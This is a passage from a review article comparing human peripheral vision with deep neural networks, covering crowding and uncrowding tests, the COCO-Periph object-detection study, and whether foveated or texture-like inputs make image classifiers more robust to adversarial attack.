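Some of these differences may come from training. A network that always sees its letter in one place can learn to ignore letters elsewhere, which would prevent it from reporting a flanker. When Lonnqvist and colleagues trained a DenseNet with the photographs upside down, crowding became equally strong in both halves of the image, although accuracy with flankers fell to about 60 per cent.

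Networks trained in the same way could also differ. For one DenseNet with targets on the right, flanker distance made little difference, while another became slightly less accurate as the flankers moved away. None of the networks had seen two letters together before the test, so some errors may be due to unfamiliar images rather than crowding. Results were especially erratic with the flankers S and H, which had never appeared in training.

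### When more flankers help

Interference from neighbours is a weak test because almost any system that combines nearby signals will show it. A harder test is uncrowding, the improvement people sometimes show when an experimenter adds more flankers.

The standard target is a vernier, two vertical lines, one above the other, with a slight sideways offset. Observers report the direction of the offset. They can judge offsets under about an eighteenth of a degree when the vernier appears alone, but need a much larger offset when a square surrounds it. Adding more squares on either side gradually restores performance. A row of seven squares spans 17 degrees, so shapes more than 8 degrees away help people judge a tiny offset. Replacing some of the squares with stars makes performance worse again.

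For people, then, accuracy follows the order

$$P_{\text{alone}} > P_{7} > P_{1}$$

where the subscript is the number of squares. Doerig, Bornet and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Bouma's window*, tested whether AlexNet follows the same order. They trained a readout for most of its stages on 250,000 verniers without flankers, then tested it on 3,000 verniers alone, 3,000 in one square and 3,000 with seven squares. In most of the convolutional stages, the readouts identified every lone vernier correctly. One square reduced accuracy sharply, and seven squares never brought any improvement over one.

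Doerig and colleagues attribute this to the network's feedforward design, in which information passes only from earlier stages to later ones. A late stage may detect a row of squares, but it can't change how an earlier stage represents the vernier. They acknowledge that a feedforward network could in principle produce uncrowding, though it might have to be extremely large. In a later article they report that other feedforward networks pretrained on photographs also failed, even ones biased towards global shape.

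### Capsule networks

That later article, *Capsule networks as recurrent models of grouping and segmentation* (Doerig, Schmittwilken and colleagues, 2020), tests a network design that sorts a picture into objects. A capsule is a group of units whose joint activity represents an object or part, along with properties such as its position and tilt. Each capsule predicts what the capsules in the next layer should represent. The capsules for a triangle and a rectangle might both predict a boat at the same angle, but houses at different angles. The network strengthens the interpretation on which the predictions agree, weakens the others, and repeats the calculation several times.

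Ten capsule networks learned to judge verniers and to recognise groups of one, three or five identical shapes. They never saw a vernier and a shape together in training. The test measured

$$U = P_{5\ \text{flankers}} - P_{1\ \text{flanker}}$$

which is positive when uncrowding occurs. It was positive for groups of identical flankers and usually not for alternating shapes, in line with human performance.

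The experimenters also reconstructed pictures from the capsules' activity to see how the networks had divided the image. With one flanker, the vernier and the flanker interfered with each other in the same capsule. With several identical flankers, the network put the flankers in a separate capsule, and the vernier became clear again. In the few cases where alternating shapes wrongly produced uncrowding, the network seemed to have confused the shapes, such as diamonds with stars, and grouped them all together.

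When Doerig and colleagues replaced the capsules with an ordinary feedforward layer, the same training did not produce uncrowding. Adding connections within that layer, or back to the layer before it, didn't help either, so repeated processing is not enough by itself. The comparison is complicated because the experimenters read the offset from the capsule reserved for verniers but from the whole last layer of the other networks. They argue that this did not limit the other networks, which performed well in training. But training contained no clutter, so that performance doesn't show whether a reserved set of units helps when flankers are present.

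The training examples also helped the capsule networks by teaching them to group identical shapes, as Doerig and colleagues acknowledge. The result shows that a network with suitable grouping can produce uncrowding, but not that it would learn human-like grouping from ordinary photographs. At the time, training capsule networks on a collection as large as ImageNet took too much computation.

An experiment on timing gives some independent support for a slow grouping process. People judged a vernier flanked by either two lines or two drawn cuboids whose inner edges were those same lines. The display lasted 20 to 640 milliseconds. Both kinds of flanker interfered at short durations. With more time, performance improved considerably for the cuboids but not for the lines. Capsule networks showed a similar difference as the number of repeated calculations rose from one to eight. The results match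 only in pattern, because nothing determines how many milliseconds one calculation represents.

### Pooling, grouping or missing feedback

The pooling account, which underlies TTM, explains why neighbours interfere but has trouble explaining uncrowding. Squares outside the vernier's pooling regions cannot affect its statistics, and squares inside those regions should make the vernier harder to see. Doerig and colleagues, including Rosenholtz, ran TTM on three kinds of flanker and found that extra flankers did not make the vernier easier to see in the synthesised images. However, they judged those images themselves, without independent observers.

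The 2019 article also suggests a possible answer to this objection to pooling. To judge a vernier, the visual system must examine exactly the right place, and crowding makes that place uncertain. A regular row of squares could help people locate the vernier, even if the statistics stay the same.

If crowding comes from pooling, there is no reason to expect a network without peripheral pooling to show crowding as people do. Experimenters should first reduce the network's input to the information that peripheral vision preserves, then compare its errors with people's. They should also check whether its critical distance grows with eccentricity, since flankers could lower its accuracy for many reasons.

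According to the grouping account, the visual system first groups elements, and only elements in the same group interfere with each other. Of the models that Doerig and colleagues tested in 2019, only one consistently produced uncrowding. That model explicitly groups shapes by linking them with illusory contours, but it failed on stars and some irregular shapes. The account also needs a measure of grouping that is independent of crowding, because otherwise researchers could explain any result by choosing the groups afterwards. People's reports of which elements seem to belong together correlate well with their performance, which provides a partial check.

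For the grouping account, uncrowding is the decisive test. Lonnqvist, Bornet and colleagues (2021), in *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision*, argue that researchers should reject any model of human vision that lacks either crowding or uncrowding. They do not require a model to reproduce the stronger interference from outer flankers, which they attribute to uneven spacing of receptors in the eye, so that difference in the table matters little by their standard. Their rule applies only to models of human vision, and an engineer who wants a network to read a crowded sign has no reason to reproduce crowding.

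Zhaoping (2026), in *Vision as looking and seeing through a bottleneck*, attributes crowding to missing feedback. On this account, only a little of the information in V1 reaches the later areas that recognise objects. Those areas form competing hypotheses and query V1 for details that would decide between them, but the queries go mainly to the part of V1 that represents central vision, so the ambiguity remains in the periphery.

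If $r$ is the information that first arrives and $r'$ the answer to a query, the odds between two hypotheses become

$$\frac{p(H_1 \mid r,r')}{p(H_2 \mid r,r')} = \frac{p(H_1 \mid r)}{p(H_2 \mid r)} \times \frac{p(r' \mid H_1,r)}{p(r' \mid H_2,r)}$$

Suppose the first signals give a 70 per cent probability of an L and 30 per cent of a T, but V1's response to the query is ten times as likely if the letter is a T as if it is an L. The probability of a T then rises from 30 to about 81 per cent. Without the query, the best guess would still be an L.

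Anatomy supports part of this account. In marmosets, feedback to V1 from the areas that recognise objects is about ten times as dense for central as for peripheral vision. Zhaoping's *The dominance of feedback mechanisms for perception in the central visual field* (2026) also tests a prediction about an illusion in which a pair of dots, one black and one white, seems to tilt at right angles to its real tilt. People normally see the illusion only in the periphery, but they also saw it in central vision when a second image replaced the dots within about 20 milliseconds, presumably too soon for feedback to help. But the experiment did not test crowding, and some crowding occurs even at the centre of gaze, where feedback should be plentiful. The account also has to explain how uncrowding can occur in the periphery.

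If missing feedback causes crowding, a feedforward network resembles peripheral vision even in the middle of the image. It would then be better to compare its errors with the errors people make in peripheral vision, or in central vision when a mask interrupts processing. A stronger test would be to add feedback only for the middle of the image and see whether crowding disappears there but remains elsewhere.

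### Transformers and vision-language models

These experiments used network designs from 2012 to 2017, and there seems to be no published test of human-like crowding in a recent vision transformer or a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures in words. The closest experiment is probably in *How Much Information Can a Vision Token Hold?* (2026), which varied font size and the spacing of lines and characters in images of text. When the lines were further apart, characters could be smaller before the model's reading began to deteriorate. This resembles crowding, but the paper attributes it to the amount of text the model must fit into each token, the unit in which it encodes part of an image. A crowding test would keep the amount of text fixed and move only the neighbouring characters.

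Other recent tests concern different problems. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that irrelevant visual items lower accuracy, but varies their number rather than their spacing. *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (2025) includes a "flanker" task, in which the model must identify a central arrow or symbol and ignore its neighbours. This task measures conflict between possible answers, not whether the neighbours make the target unrecognisable.

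The AlexNet result may not apply to transformers, which can compare distant patches of an image from the first layer. A row of squares could therefore affect how a transformer represents the vernier in its early layers. *MindSet* (2024), a collection of psychological tests for networks, includes verniers with up to three rows and seven columns of flankers. It trains its readout on images that contain both verniers and flankers, placed apart, so seeing them together is not entirely new at test. Running these tests on transformers would show whether they use distant shapes to separate a target from its neighbours.

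## Detecting objects in simulated peripheral images

Some of the crowding experiments lowered a picture's resolution towards its edges, but none limited a network to the texture statistics that models of peripheral vision keep. In *COCO-Periph*, Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2024) applied this limit to photographs of everyday scenes and compared object detectors with people. A detector draws boxes around the objects it finds and gives each box a category and a confidence score between 0 and 1. They chose detection over naming because people can often guess what an object is from its surroundings, even when something covers it. The photographs came from MS-COCO (COCO for short), a public collection in which people have marked and labelled the objects.

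### One eccentricity for the whole picture

The original TTM needs a point of gaze. To study one object at four eccentricities, an experimenter would have to pick four points of gaze and synthesise an image for each, then start again for the next object in the same picture. Harrington and colleagues instead gave every pooling region in the picture the size that TTM would use at a single eccentricity $\varphi_0$:

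$$D(x) = s\,\varphi_0 \quad \text{for every position } x$$

They call this the uniform TTM. They assumed 16 pixels per degree, so at a scaling of 0.5, a region would be 40 pixels wide for an eccentricity of 5 degrees and 160 pixels wide for 20 degrees.

The uniform TTM renders a whole scene as if all of it lay at the same distance from the point of gaze, such as 15 degrees. Nobody could see a scene this way, but one such image serves for every object in the picture, and the experimenters can synthesise it in advance. This matters because a detector in training goes through hundreds of thousands of images many times, and even the uniform TTM takes two to three hours per image on one processor core. Harrington and colleagues rendered COCO's validation and test photographs for 5, 10, 15 and 20 degrees, along with most of the 118,000 training photographs, from 74,000 of them at 5 degrees to nearly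 all at 15. The training images alone would have taken a single core roughly 90 to 140 years. At a supercomputing centre, the work took more than six months of computing.

A program can also combine the stored images to simulate looking at a single point. It keeps a disc of the original photograph in the middle, surrounds it with rings cut from the 5, 10, 15 and 20 degree versions, and blends the borders. This takes 50 milliseconds.

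### How far average precision falls

The usual score for a detector is average precision, which runs from 0 to 100. A detector scores higher when its boxes have the right category and closely match the boxes people drew, and lower when it misses objects or produces false alarms. Harrington and colleagues first ran existing detectors on the transformed validation photographs. They later trained one of them, Faster-RCNN-R50, on the new images in two ways.

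| Detector | Original | 5° | 10° | 15° | 20° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-FocalNet-Large | 58.4 | 51.6 | 44.4 | 20.2 | 15.0 |
| DINO-Swin-Tiny | 51.3 | 44.0 | 34.1 | 11.1 | 7.6 |
| FoveaBox | 40.4 | 33.2 | 23.4 | 7.5 | 5.3 |
| Faster-RCNN-R50 | 36.7 | 29.4 | 19.9 | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| Same, fine-tuned on COCO-Periph | 36.1 | 31.8 | 27.7 | 13.9 | 10.8 |
| Same, trained from scratch on COCO-Periph | 33.8 | 30.5 | 28.1 | 15.8 | 12.7 |

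The two DINO detectors are transformers that learn partly by correcting boxes with deliberately added errors. They had the highest starting scores, and the larger one kept about a quarter of its score at 20 degrees, while the ordinary Faster-RCNN kept about a ninth. FoveaBox uses an idea based on the human fovea to place its boxes, but its score fell about as much as those of the other older designs.

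We can't use these scores to compare detectors with people. The synthesis may move an object anywhere within a pooling region, but the correct boxes stay where people drew them on the original photograph. A detector that finds the displaced object may therefore get no credit for it, and the problem grows with eccentricity. Harrington and colleagues needed a task that both people and detectors could do, and in which such shifts would not count as errors.

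### What people had to do

The researchers picked 26 validation photographs, each with a small or medium-sized target that was the only labelled object of its kind. They then made a second version of each photograph by removing the target with a program that fills the gap with plausible background. In one pair, the removed object is a wine glass.

Harrington and colleagues kept the data from ten of the twelve participants, excluding one because of a computer fault and one because a contact lens interfered with eye tracking. On each trial the observer looked at a cross 5, 10, 15 or 20 degrees from the target, and arrows marked where to attend. One version of the photograph appeared for 400 milliseconds, then a patch of noise for 500, then the other version and more noise. The noise hid the flicker that would otherwise have revealed the change. The object's name appeared on the screen only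 after this sequence, and the observer had 1.5 seconds to answer whether the object had appeared or disappeared. This is a two-interval forced choice, a two-alternative task in which the options are shown one after the other.

Each observer saw every pair ten times at every eccentricity, for a total of 1,040 trials. If the observer's gaze strayed more than 2 degrees from the cross, the program stopped the trial and repeated it later. Peeking is therefore a much smaller worry here than in the experiment by Harrington and Deza.

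People in this experiment saw ordinary photographs, so the loss of detail came from their own peripheral vision. MIT's *Researchers enhance peripheral vision in AI models* (2024) says that both people and models viewed transformed pairs, but this is true only of a smaller control experiment. In the same article, Anne Harrington says people did so well that the group went through at least ten sets of images that were too easy, and kept moving to smaller objects. The final set is therefore harder for people than everyday scenes.

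In the final set, accuracy was high at 5 degrees and fell with eccentricity for every picture. It fell to chance on about 30 per cent of the pictures, but observers easily detected a few targets even at 20 degrees. These targets tended to stand out in colour from their background and have little around them.

### The same choice for a detector

A detector takes one image at a time and can't be asked which of two contains an object, so Harrington and colleagues worked out its choice from its boxes:

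1. They synthesised ten uniform TTM images from the photograph with the object and ten from the one without, each from different noise. Pairing every image of the first kind with every image of the second gives 100 pairs for each photograph and eccentricity.
2. They ran the detector on each image and kept even very doubtful boxes, with scores down to 0.01.
3. They took the box that people had drawn around the target and padded it by half the width of a pooling region, to allow for the shifts.
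4. They added up the scores of all the boxes that lay at least 75 per cent inside the padded box, whatever their category.
5. They counted the pair as correct if the image with the object had the higher total, and as half correct if the totals were equal.

If $b$ is a proposed box, $s_b$ its score and $B$ the padded box, the total for an image is

$$S = \sum_{b:\ |b \cap B|/|b| \,\ge\, 0.75} s_b$$

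and accuracy over the 100 pairs is

$$A = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\Big(\mathbf{1}[S_i^{\text{present}} > S_j^{\text{absent}}] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[S_i^{\text{present}} = S_j^{\text{absent}}]\Big)$$

The 100 pairs contain only 20 different images, so they carry less information than 100 separate trials would.

Most of these choices favour the detectors. Harrington and colleagues used only photographs in which a Faster-RCNN found the target with at least 50 per cent confidence before any transformation. In scoring, they ignored the category because a person could also answer correctly by noticing something in the right place without identifying it. They tried stricter scoring rules, such as requiring the right category or averaging instead of summing, and adopted the rule that gave detectors the best results. The other rules showed similar trends.

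Ties made up 2.7 per cent of pairs for the ordinary Faster-RCNN at 5 degrees, 11 per cent at 10, 13.7 per cent at 15 and 9.2 per cent at 20. In every tie, the detector had proposed no box in the target area of either image. Counting such a pair as half correct gives the detector the score it would get on average by guessing.

### Critical eccentricity

For each picture, Harrington and colleagues fitted a falling curve to accuracy, separately for people and for each detector. With chance at one half, it can be written as

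$$P(\varphi) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\varphi - \mu}{\sigma}\right)\right]$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At $\varphi = \mu$ the curve passes through 75 per cent, halfway between perfect and guessing. This $\mu$ is the critical eccentricity, and a larger value means that the observer can still detect the object further out. The other constant, $\sigma$, sets how gradually accuracy falls. Harrington and colleagues dropped two of the 26 pictures because the curve fitted them badly. Where people still did well at 20 degrees, $\mu$ lies beyond the range they tested and is only an extrapolation.

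People's critical eccentricity exceeded the detectors' by more than 5 degrees. Human accuracy fell gradually with eccentricity on most pictures, while many detectors did well at 5 degrees and dropped to chance soon beyond that.

Two details of the set-up could have affected these numbers. First, observers could look up to 2 degrees from the cross, which might have brought the target a little closer to the centre of their gaze, but the gap is much larger than 2 degrees. Second, Harrington and colleagues give the control experiment's display as 22 pixels per degree, similar to the main experiment, but the transformation uses 16. If they showed the photographs without enlarging them, targets looked about a quarter smaller to people than in the simulation. That would have made the task harder for people, so the true gap would be larger.

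Images that were hard for people were not reliably hard for detectors. The critical eccentricities for people and detectors were generally only weakly correlated, with the strongest correlations for the DINO detectors. This matters for predicting whether a driver will notice a hazard, one of the uses Harrington and colleagues have in mind. A detector that matched drivers' average accuracy would be of little help if it missed different objects.

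### Training on the transformed images

The most obvious explanation for the gap is that the detectors had not been trained on such images. Harrington and colleagues therefore trained Faster-RCNN-R50 on 55,000 original photographs and 55,000 transformed images at each of the four eccentricities. They fine-tuned one version, making small adjustments to the already trained detector. They trained the other to detect objects from scratch, although the part that extracts image features had already been trained to classify ImageNet photographs.

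The version trained from scratch did best of all the detectors on the forced-choice task. Its critical eccentricity was nearly 5 degrees greater than the ordinary Faster-RCNN's, but still lower than people's. The fine-tuned version improved less, perhaps because of its low learning rate. Training from scratch also lowered average precision on ordinary photographs by 2.9 points.

This detector beat DINO-FocalNet in the forced choice, which is odd because FocalNet had the higher average precision at every eccentricity. To find out what the training had improved, Harrington and colleagues gave each version of the detector the padded target box, so it didn't have to search for one, and compared the probabilities it assigned to the target's category in the two images. On this test, the version trained from scratch did worse than the ordinary one. Training seems to have helped the detector notice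 objects more than identify them. MIT's article overstates the benefit by crediting the training with better recognition as well. Harrington and colleagues remark that this pattern would suit one job of peripheral vision, deciding where to look next.

### Object size and clutter

People's critical eccentricity was higher for larger targets and lower for pictures with more labelled objects. The detectors showed no strong relationship with either, even after training on COCO-Periph.

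The clutter result is surprising because pooling jumbles neighbouring objects, so a detector gets less usable information about a target in a crowded scene than about an isolated one. If crowding doesn't affect the detector's accuracy, something else must be limiting that accuracy.

But the evidence is weak because it comes from only 24 pictures. With so few, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to differ reliably from zero, so a moderate effect could easily go undetected. The measure of clutter is also crude, because it counts labels in the whole picture, while crowding depends on what is close to the target. COCO also leaves many objects unlabelled.

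A floor effect may also hide the relationship between object size and critical eccentricity. If a detector fails just beyond 5 degrees on nearly every picture, its critical eccentricities are all low and size can make little difference. This explanation is less convincing for the version trained from scratch, whose critical eccentricity was nearly 5 degrees greater and which still didn't respond to size as people do. Harrington suggested to MIT that the models may not use context as people do. Researchers could check this by varying the spacing and size of objects within the same scene, so that each picture served as its own comparison.

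### Why detectors lose the object sooner

Training narrowed the gap but didn't close it, so unfamiliar images are part of the explanation but probably not all of it. *Object Detection in Deep Neural Networks Differs from Humans in the Periphery*, a workshop abstract on these experiments, concludes that input data alone won't make detectors perform like people and that later stages of processing may have to change. That goes a little further than the evidence, because Harrington and colleagues trained only a Faster-RCNN, a design from 2015. They lacked the computing power to train the transformers. DINO-FocalNet did much better than Faster-RCNN on the transformed images before any training, and nobody knows how well it would do after training on 275,000 examples.

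The simulation may also contribute to the detectors' poor performance. TTM sometimes underestimates what people can do in the periphery, and most tests of it used grey images. If it discards too much information, the detectors had a harder task than people looking at real photographs. Harrington and colleagues argue that TTM uses the same statistics at every eccentricity, so its faults can't explain why detectors fail so suddenly. This argument isn't quite convincing, because the regions over which TTM computes those statistics grow with eccentricity, and an object may lose its outline rather abruptly once a region is large enough to contain it. Average precision also fell most steeply between 10 and 15 degrees for every detector they tested, including those trained on the transformed images, which suggests that something in the images or the scoring contributes to the drop.

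The control experiment is a better answer. Three people new to the research and two experts did the same forced-choice task with uniform TTM images. Participants could look straight at the images, and a cue showed them beforehand where the target would be. They were about as accurate as the people who had seen the original photographs in their peripheral vision. The transformed images therefore still contained enough information for the task, but the detectors failed to use it.

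The control also removes another difference between the human and machine tasks. In the main experiment, the two photographs on each trial were identical except for the target, so an observer could succeed by noticing any change. The detectors compared two separately synthesized images, whose backgrounds also differed. People who viewed the transformed images could still do the task despite these background differences.

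The observers still had one advantage over the detectors, because each observer saw the same 26 scenes 40 times and could learn, for example, that a pale smear on the left of a certain kitchen meant the object was there. Scores in the main experiment rose slightly with practice, even without feedback. The detectors processed each image independently. Showing each scene to each person only once would remove this advantage, but it would require far more scenes or far more people.

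Harrington and colleagues also repeated the machine task with the original TTM and with the stitched images. The detectors performed about as they had before, so the uniform pooling does not explain their results.

The remaining explanation is the task that detectors learn. Training rewards them for labelled, tightly fitting boxes, so a detector may draw no box around a distorted object even if its internal features still differ between the two images. Harrington and colleagues think that training on a variety of tasks might bring detectors closer to people than training to maximise one score. A simpler first step would be to train a small readout on the detector's internal features to choose between the two images, as Doerig and colleagues did for verniers. If the readout did as well as people, the features would still contain the necessary information, and the fault would lie in how the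 detector turns them into boxes. If the readout also failed, the information would have been lost earlier.

### Corrupted images

Training on distorted images might also make a detector more robust to other kinds of image corruption. Harrington and colleagues tested this with COCO-C, which applies 15 types of corruption to COCO photographs, such as noise, blur and changes in contrast, at five levels of severity. Unlike adversarial attacks, these corruptions don't depend on the network being tested.

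| Faster-RCNN-R50 | Average precision, original photographs | Average over all corruptions | Mildest level | Most severe level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.7 | 17.34 | 25.08 | 9.57 |
| Fine-tuned on COCO-Periph | 36.1 | 17.47 | 24.80 | 9.84 |
| Trained from scratch on COCO-Periph | 33.8 | 16.72 | 23.28 | 9.88 |

According to the article's text, the version trained from scratch did slightly better than the ordinary one over all corruptions, but its score in the table is lower, 16.72 against 17.34. Only the fine-tuned version scored higher than the ordinary one, by 0.13 points. The claim holds in relative terms, because the version trained from scratch started from a lower score. It kept 49 per cent of its average precision under corruption, and the ordinary version kept 47 per cent. The difference is small by either measure, and it comes from one trained detector of each kind.

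Scores for some types of image corruption changed more than the averages, in both directions. With elastic distortion, which stretches and squeezes parts of the picture, the score rose from 11.94 for the ordinary version to 15.02 after training from scratch. With altered brightness, it fell from 28.29 to 25.31. Scores also fell slightly for noise and changes in contrast. Harrington, DuTell and colleagues describe the same pattern in *Evaluating Peripheral Vision as an Input Transformation to Understand Object Detection Model Behavior*, with gains for geometric and severe corruptions and losses for noise-like ones. The gains make sense because the TTM moves small pieces of a picture around, much as elastic distortion does, and the detector had been trained on such images.

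Harrington and colleagues did not test adversarial attacks. Their detector became less robust to noise, which gives no particular reason to expect it to resist attacks better. But random noise is different enough from the computed perturbations used in attacks that this result can't show whether it would.

### Later work

No later study seems to have tested newer detectors or vision-language models on COCO-Periph. The detectors in the original comparison date from 2022 at the latest, so the human lead may have shrunk since.

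Several recent projects simulate the periphery with blur instead, which takes a fraction of a second to compute. *Why We Look Where We Look* (2026), which models where people direct their gaze, sets the resolution at eccentricity $\theta$ to

$$R = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \theta}$$

so that it falls to half at $\theta = \alpha$. *Predicting Reaction Time to Comprehend Scenes with Foveated Scene Understanding Maps* (2025) blurs each scene around 108 to 136 points of gaze in turn and has a vision-language model such as GPT-4o describe every version. *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* even trains on the same COCO photographs, about 118,000 of them, but represents the periphery by shrinking each picture and enlarging it again. Blur leaves out crowding, so none of these simulations would reproduce the clutter effect that Harrington and colleagues found in people.

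Members of the group have meanwhile revisited the statistics. In *GramStatTexNet*, DuTell, Yun and colleagues (2026) correlate every filter's output with every other's, which gives 28,929 numbers for each region. Textures synthesised to match only the 1,758 that resemble part of the Portilla–Simoncelli list looked only roughly like the originals. Much of a texture's appearance evidently depends on correlations that the older list leaves out, such as those between filters that differ in size, orientation and colour at once. If people use these correlations in peripheral vision, TTM discards information that it should keep.

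The full set is too large to model what the periphery loses. It needs 3.3 million numbers for one example scene, while the picture has only 1.2 million. A reduced set of 5,000 per region needs 575,000. DuTell and colleagues think the scene synthesised from it still looks good, but they have not yet tested this on observers.

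## Whether peripheral-style processing makes a network resist attack

Researchers have given networks cropped, unevenly sampled, blurred or texture-like images to test whether losing peripheral information protects them against adversarial attack. In each case, they reported that the network resisted attack better than an ordinary one. But the gains were smaller than those from adversarial training wherever researchers compared the two, and much of the most thoroughly tested gain came from random noise.

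### Peripheral views as a regulariser

Harrington and Deza give a reason to expect some protection. People can't owe their robustness to adversarial training, since nobody calculates worst-case perturbations for an infant to practise on. Ilyas and colleagues had shown that ordinary training also produces some robustness if the training images contain mainly the features that a robust network uses. Harrington and Deza suggest that peripheral vision supplies such images:

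1. People who are learning to recognise an object look straight at it, but they also look around, so they see it both centrally and peripherally.
2. The peripheral view is scrambled. People learn to move their eyes towards it, and so come to associate the scrambled view with the same object.
3. They therefore learn a whole spread of views for each class instead of a single sharp one. The average view stays the same, but the variation around it grows.
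4. The boundary between two classes has to leave room for this wider spread, so a small perturbation of the sharp view no longer crosses it.

Harrington and Deza conjecture that the periphery is a natural regulariser, meaning something that keeps a model from fitting its training examples too closely. They illustrate the idea with a drawing but did not test it.

The last step needs an extra condition, which a simplified case makes clear. Suppose a network's score is a weighted sum of pixels, $w \cdot x$, and the peripheral version of an image is $x + \eta$, where $\eta$ averages zero and has covariance $\Sigma$. If training minimises the squared error, the average loss is

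$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - w\cdot(x+\eta))^2\big] = (y - w\cdot x)^2 + w^{\top}\Sigma\, w$$

The second term discourages large weights, but only in the directions in which peripheral views vary. An attacker with an $\ell_2$ limit of $\epsilon$ can move the score by $\epsilon\|w\|_2$ by changing the input in the direction of $w$. Peripheral views therefore protect the network only if they vary in the directions an attacker would use. White noise varies equally in every direction, so it should protect at least as broadly as any peripheral distortion of the same total size. An experiment on the conjecture therefore needs white noise as a control.

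A direct test would train a network on both sharp and peripherally processed images, then attack it on sharp images without that processing. Most of the experiments below keep the processing in place during the attack, so their results reflect both what the network learned and whatever the processing filters out.

### How a defence can look stronger than it is

Most of the early tests used the repeated small steps of an attacker who knows the weights, a method called projected gradient descent (PGD):

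$$x_{i+1} = \text{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big(x_i + \lambda\, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x_i), y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the step size, and the clipping keeps the image within $\epsilon$ of the original. If PGD fails, there may be no successful perturbation within the limit, or the attack may have failed to find one that exists.

One cause of such misses is gradient masking. Suppose a network first rounds every pixel value to the nearest ten. Tiny changes usually don't affect the rounded value, so the calculated gradient is zero and PGD doesn't change the image. But changing a pixel from 124 to 126 changes its rounded value from 120 to 130, so the rounding enlarges the perturbation. An attacker can overcome the masking with a straight-through estimator, which calculates the gradient as if the rounding step were not there.

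Randomness causes a similar problem. If the network adds fresh noise every time it runs, a gradient calculated with one sample of noise may not suit the next. The remedy, expectation over transformation, averages the gradient over many samples:

$$g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(f_\theta(t_j(x)), y)$$

where $t_j$ is one random version of the processing. An evaluation that ignores the randomness will overestimate robustness. So will one that stops after too few steps, even if the network is neither random nor masked.

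Several checks can reveal these faults. With no limit on the perturbation, accuracy should fall to zero. An attack with many steps should do at least as well as one with a single step, and an attack that uses the network's own gradient should beat one that uses another network's gradient. Passing these checks doesn't prove that the attack is as strong as it could be.

AutoAttack is a stricter standard. Hoak and colleagues describe it as a set of gradient-based attacks plus one that doesn't use the gradient, with no settings for the evaluator to choose. Two of the attacks are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its own step size, with different loss functions. A third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Square Attack tries random changes to square patches and uses only the network's outputs, so masked gradients don't affect it. An image counts as correctly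 classified only if the network labels it correctly under all four attacks.

A fixed set of attacks can miss a weakness specific to one defence. An adaptive evaluation uses attacks designed for the defence being tested, for example by averaging over its random choices. If the defence selects where to fixate, an attacker could also try to shift the fixation to an uninformative part of the image.

In 2020 Joel Dapello and colleagues built the VOne networks by putting a fixed model of V1, with noisy responses, in front of ordinary networks. They reported better resistance to attack with no loss of accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Hoak and colleagues tried to include seven VOne networks in their correlation study, but AutoAttack would not run on them. They attribute this to altered or masked gradients and suspect that earlier work overestimated the networks' robustness. Their suspicion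 is reasonable, but because AutoAttack did not run, they have not shown that a suitable attack would defeat these networks.

### Cropping the picture

The earliest of these defences leaves the network unchanged. In *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015) cropped the attacked image before classifying it. They tested three ImageNet networks and counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's top five guesses.

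Researchers looked for the smallest perturbation to each photograph that caused an error. These perturbations reduced AlexNet's accuracy from 78.4 to 0.5 per cent. Cropping the attacked images to a hand-drawn box around the object raised accuracy to 78.0 per cent, and cropping them around locations from a model of human gaze raised it to 70.8 per cent. The other two networks recovered similarly.

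Luo and colleagues explain the recovery by noting that a network's score changes almost linearly close to the original photograph. After a crop $T$, the score is roughly

$$w\cdot T(x) + w\cdot T(\delta)$$

The first term stays high because the network has learned to recognise objects at many positions and sizes. The perturbation $\delta$ was calculated for one exact arrangement of pixels, so shifting or stretching it weakens its effect.

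The choice of attack also explains part of the recovery. The smallest successful perturbation only just causes an error, so almost any disturbance may undo it. When Luo and colleagues used fixed-size perturbations that were barely visible or invisible, cropping raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points.

A more serious objection is that the attacker did not know which crop would be used. When Luo and colleagues also attacked the cropped image directly, accuracy fell to 2–3 per cent, and shifting the crop brought it back to 77–83 per cent. They regard this as a strength, because the defender can always choose another crop after seeing the attack. But an attacker can prepare for that by averaging the gradient over many crops, and Luo and colleagues did not test this.

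The experiment is also weak evidence about the periphery. Cropping an image removes the surroundings instead of degrading them, so the experiment is closer to a test of moving the gaze.

### Sampling like a retina

In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, Reddy, Pant and colleagues (2020) trained networks with two kinds of foveated input. The "retinal" network received a warped image, with pixels sampled densely around a fixation point and increasingly sparsely further out, like the cones in the eye. The "cortical" network received four square crops around the fixation point, from 40 to 240 pixels wide, all resized to 40 pixels, and processed each in a separate branch. The fixation point was random during training. At test, each network averaged its scores over five fixed points, one at the centre and four towards the corners.

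The main comparison was with a network that averaged over five ordinary crops, which controlled for the benefit of using several views of an image. Most tests used five steps of PGD. Retinal and cortical inputs both improved accuracy by 0 to 30 points for $\epsilon$ up to 0.02, or about 5/255, but made no significant difference against larger attacks. Without an attack, accuracy on full ImageNet was 62.9 per cent for the retinal network, 61.3 for the ordinary crops and 56.3 for the cortical network.

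On CIFAR-10, Reddy and colleagues also compared their networks with an adversarially trained one. The foveated networks beat the ordinary ones but not the adversarially trained one, and by $\epsilon$ = 0.05 every network without adversarial training scored about zero.

Reddy and colleagues then used ten ImageNet classes to look for the source of the gain. Shrinking the whole image evenly and then enlarging it made the network less robust than the best ordinary one, so a general loss of resolution does not explain the retinal result, and the unevenness evidently matters. They suspect that it makes the network rely on larger features, but they didn't test this. For the cortical network, blurring alone helped a little and using only the largest, most reduced crop helped more, but neither helped as much as using all four crops together.

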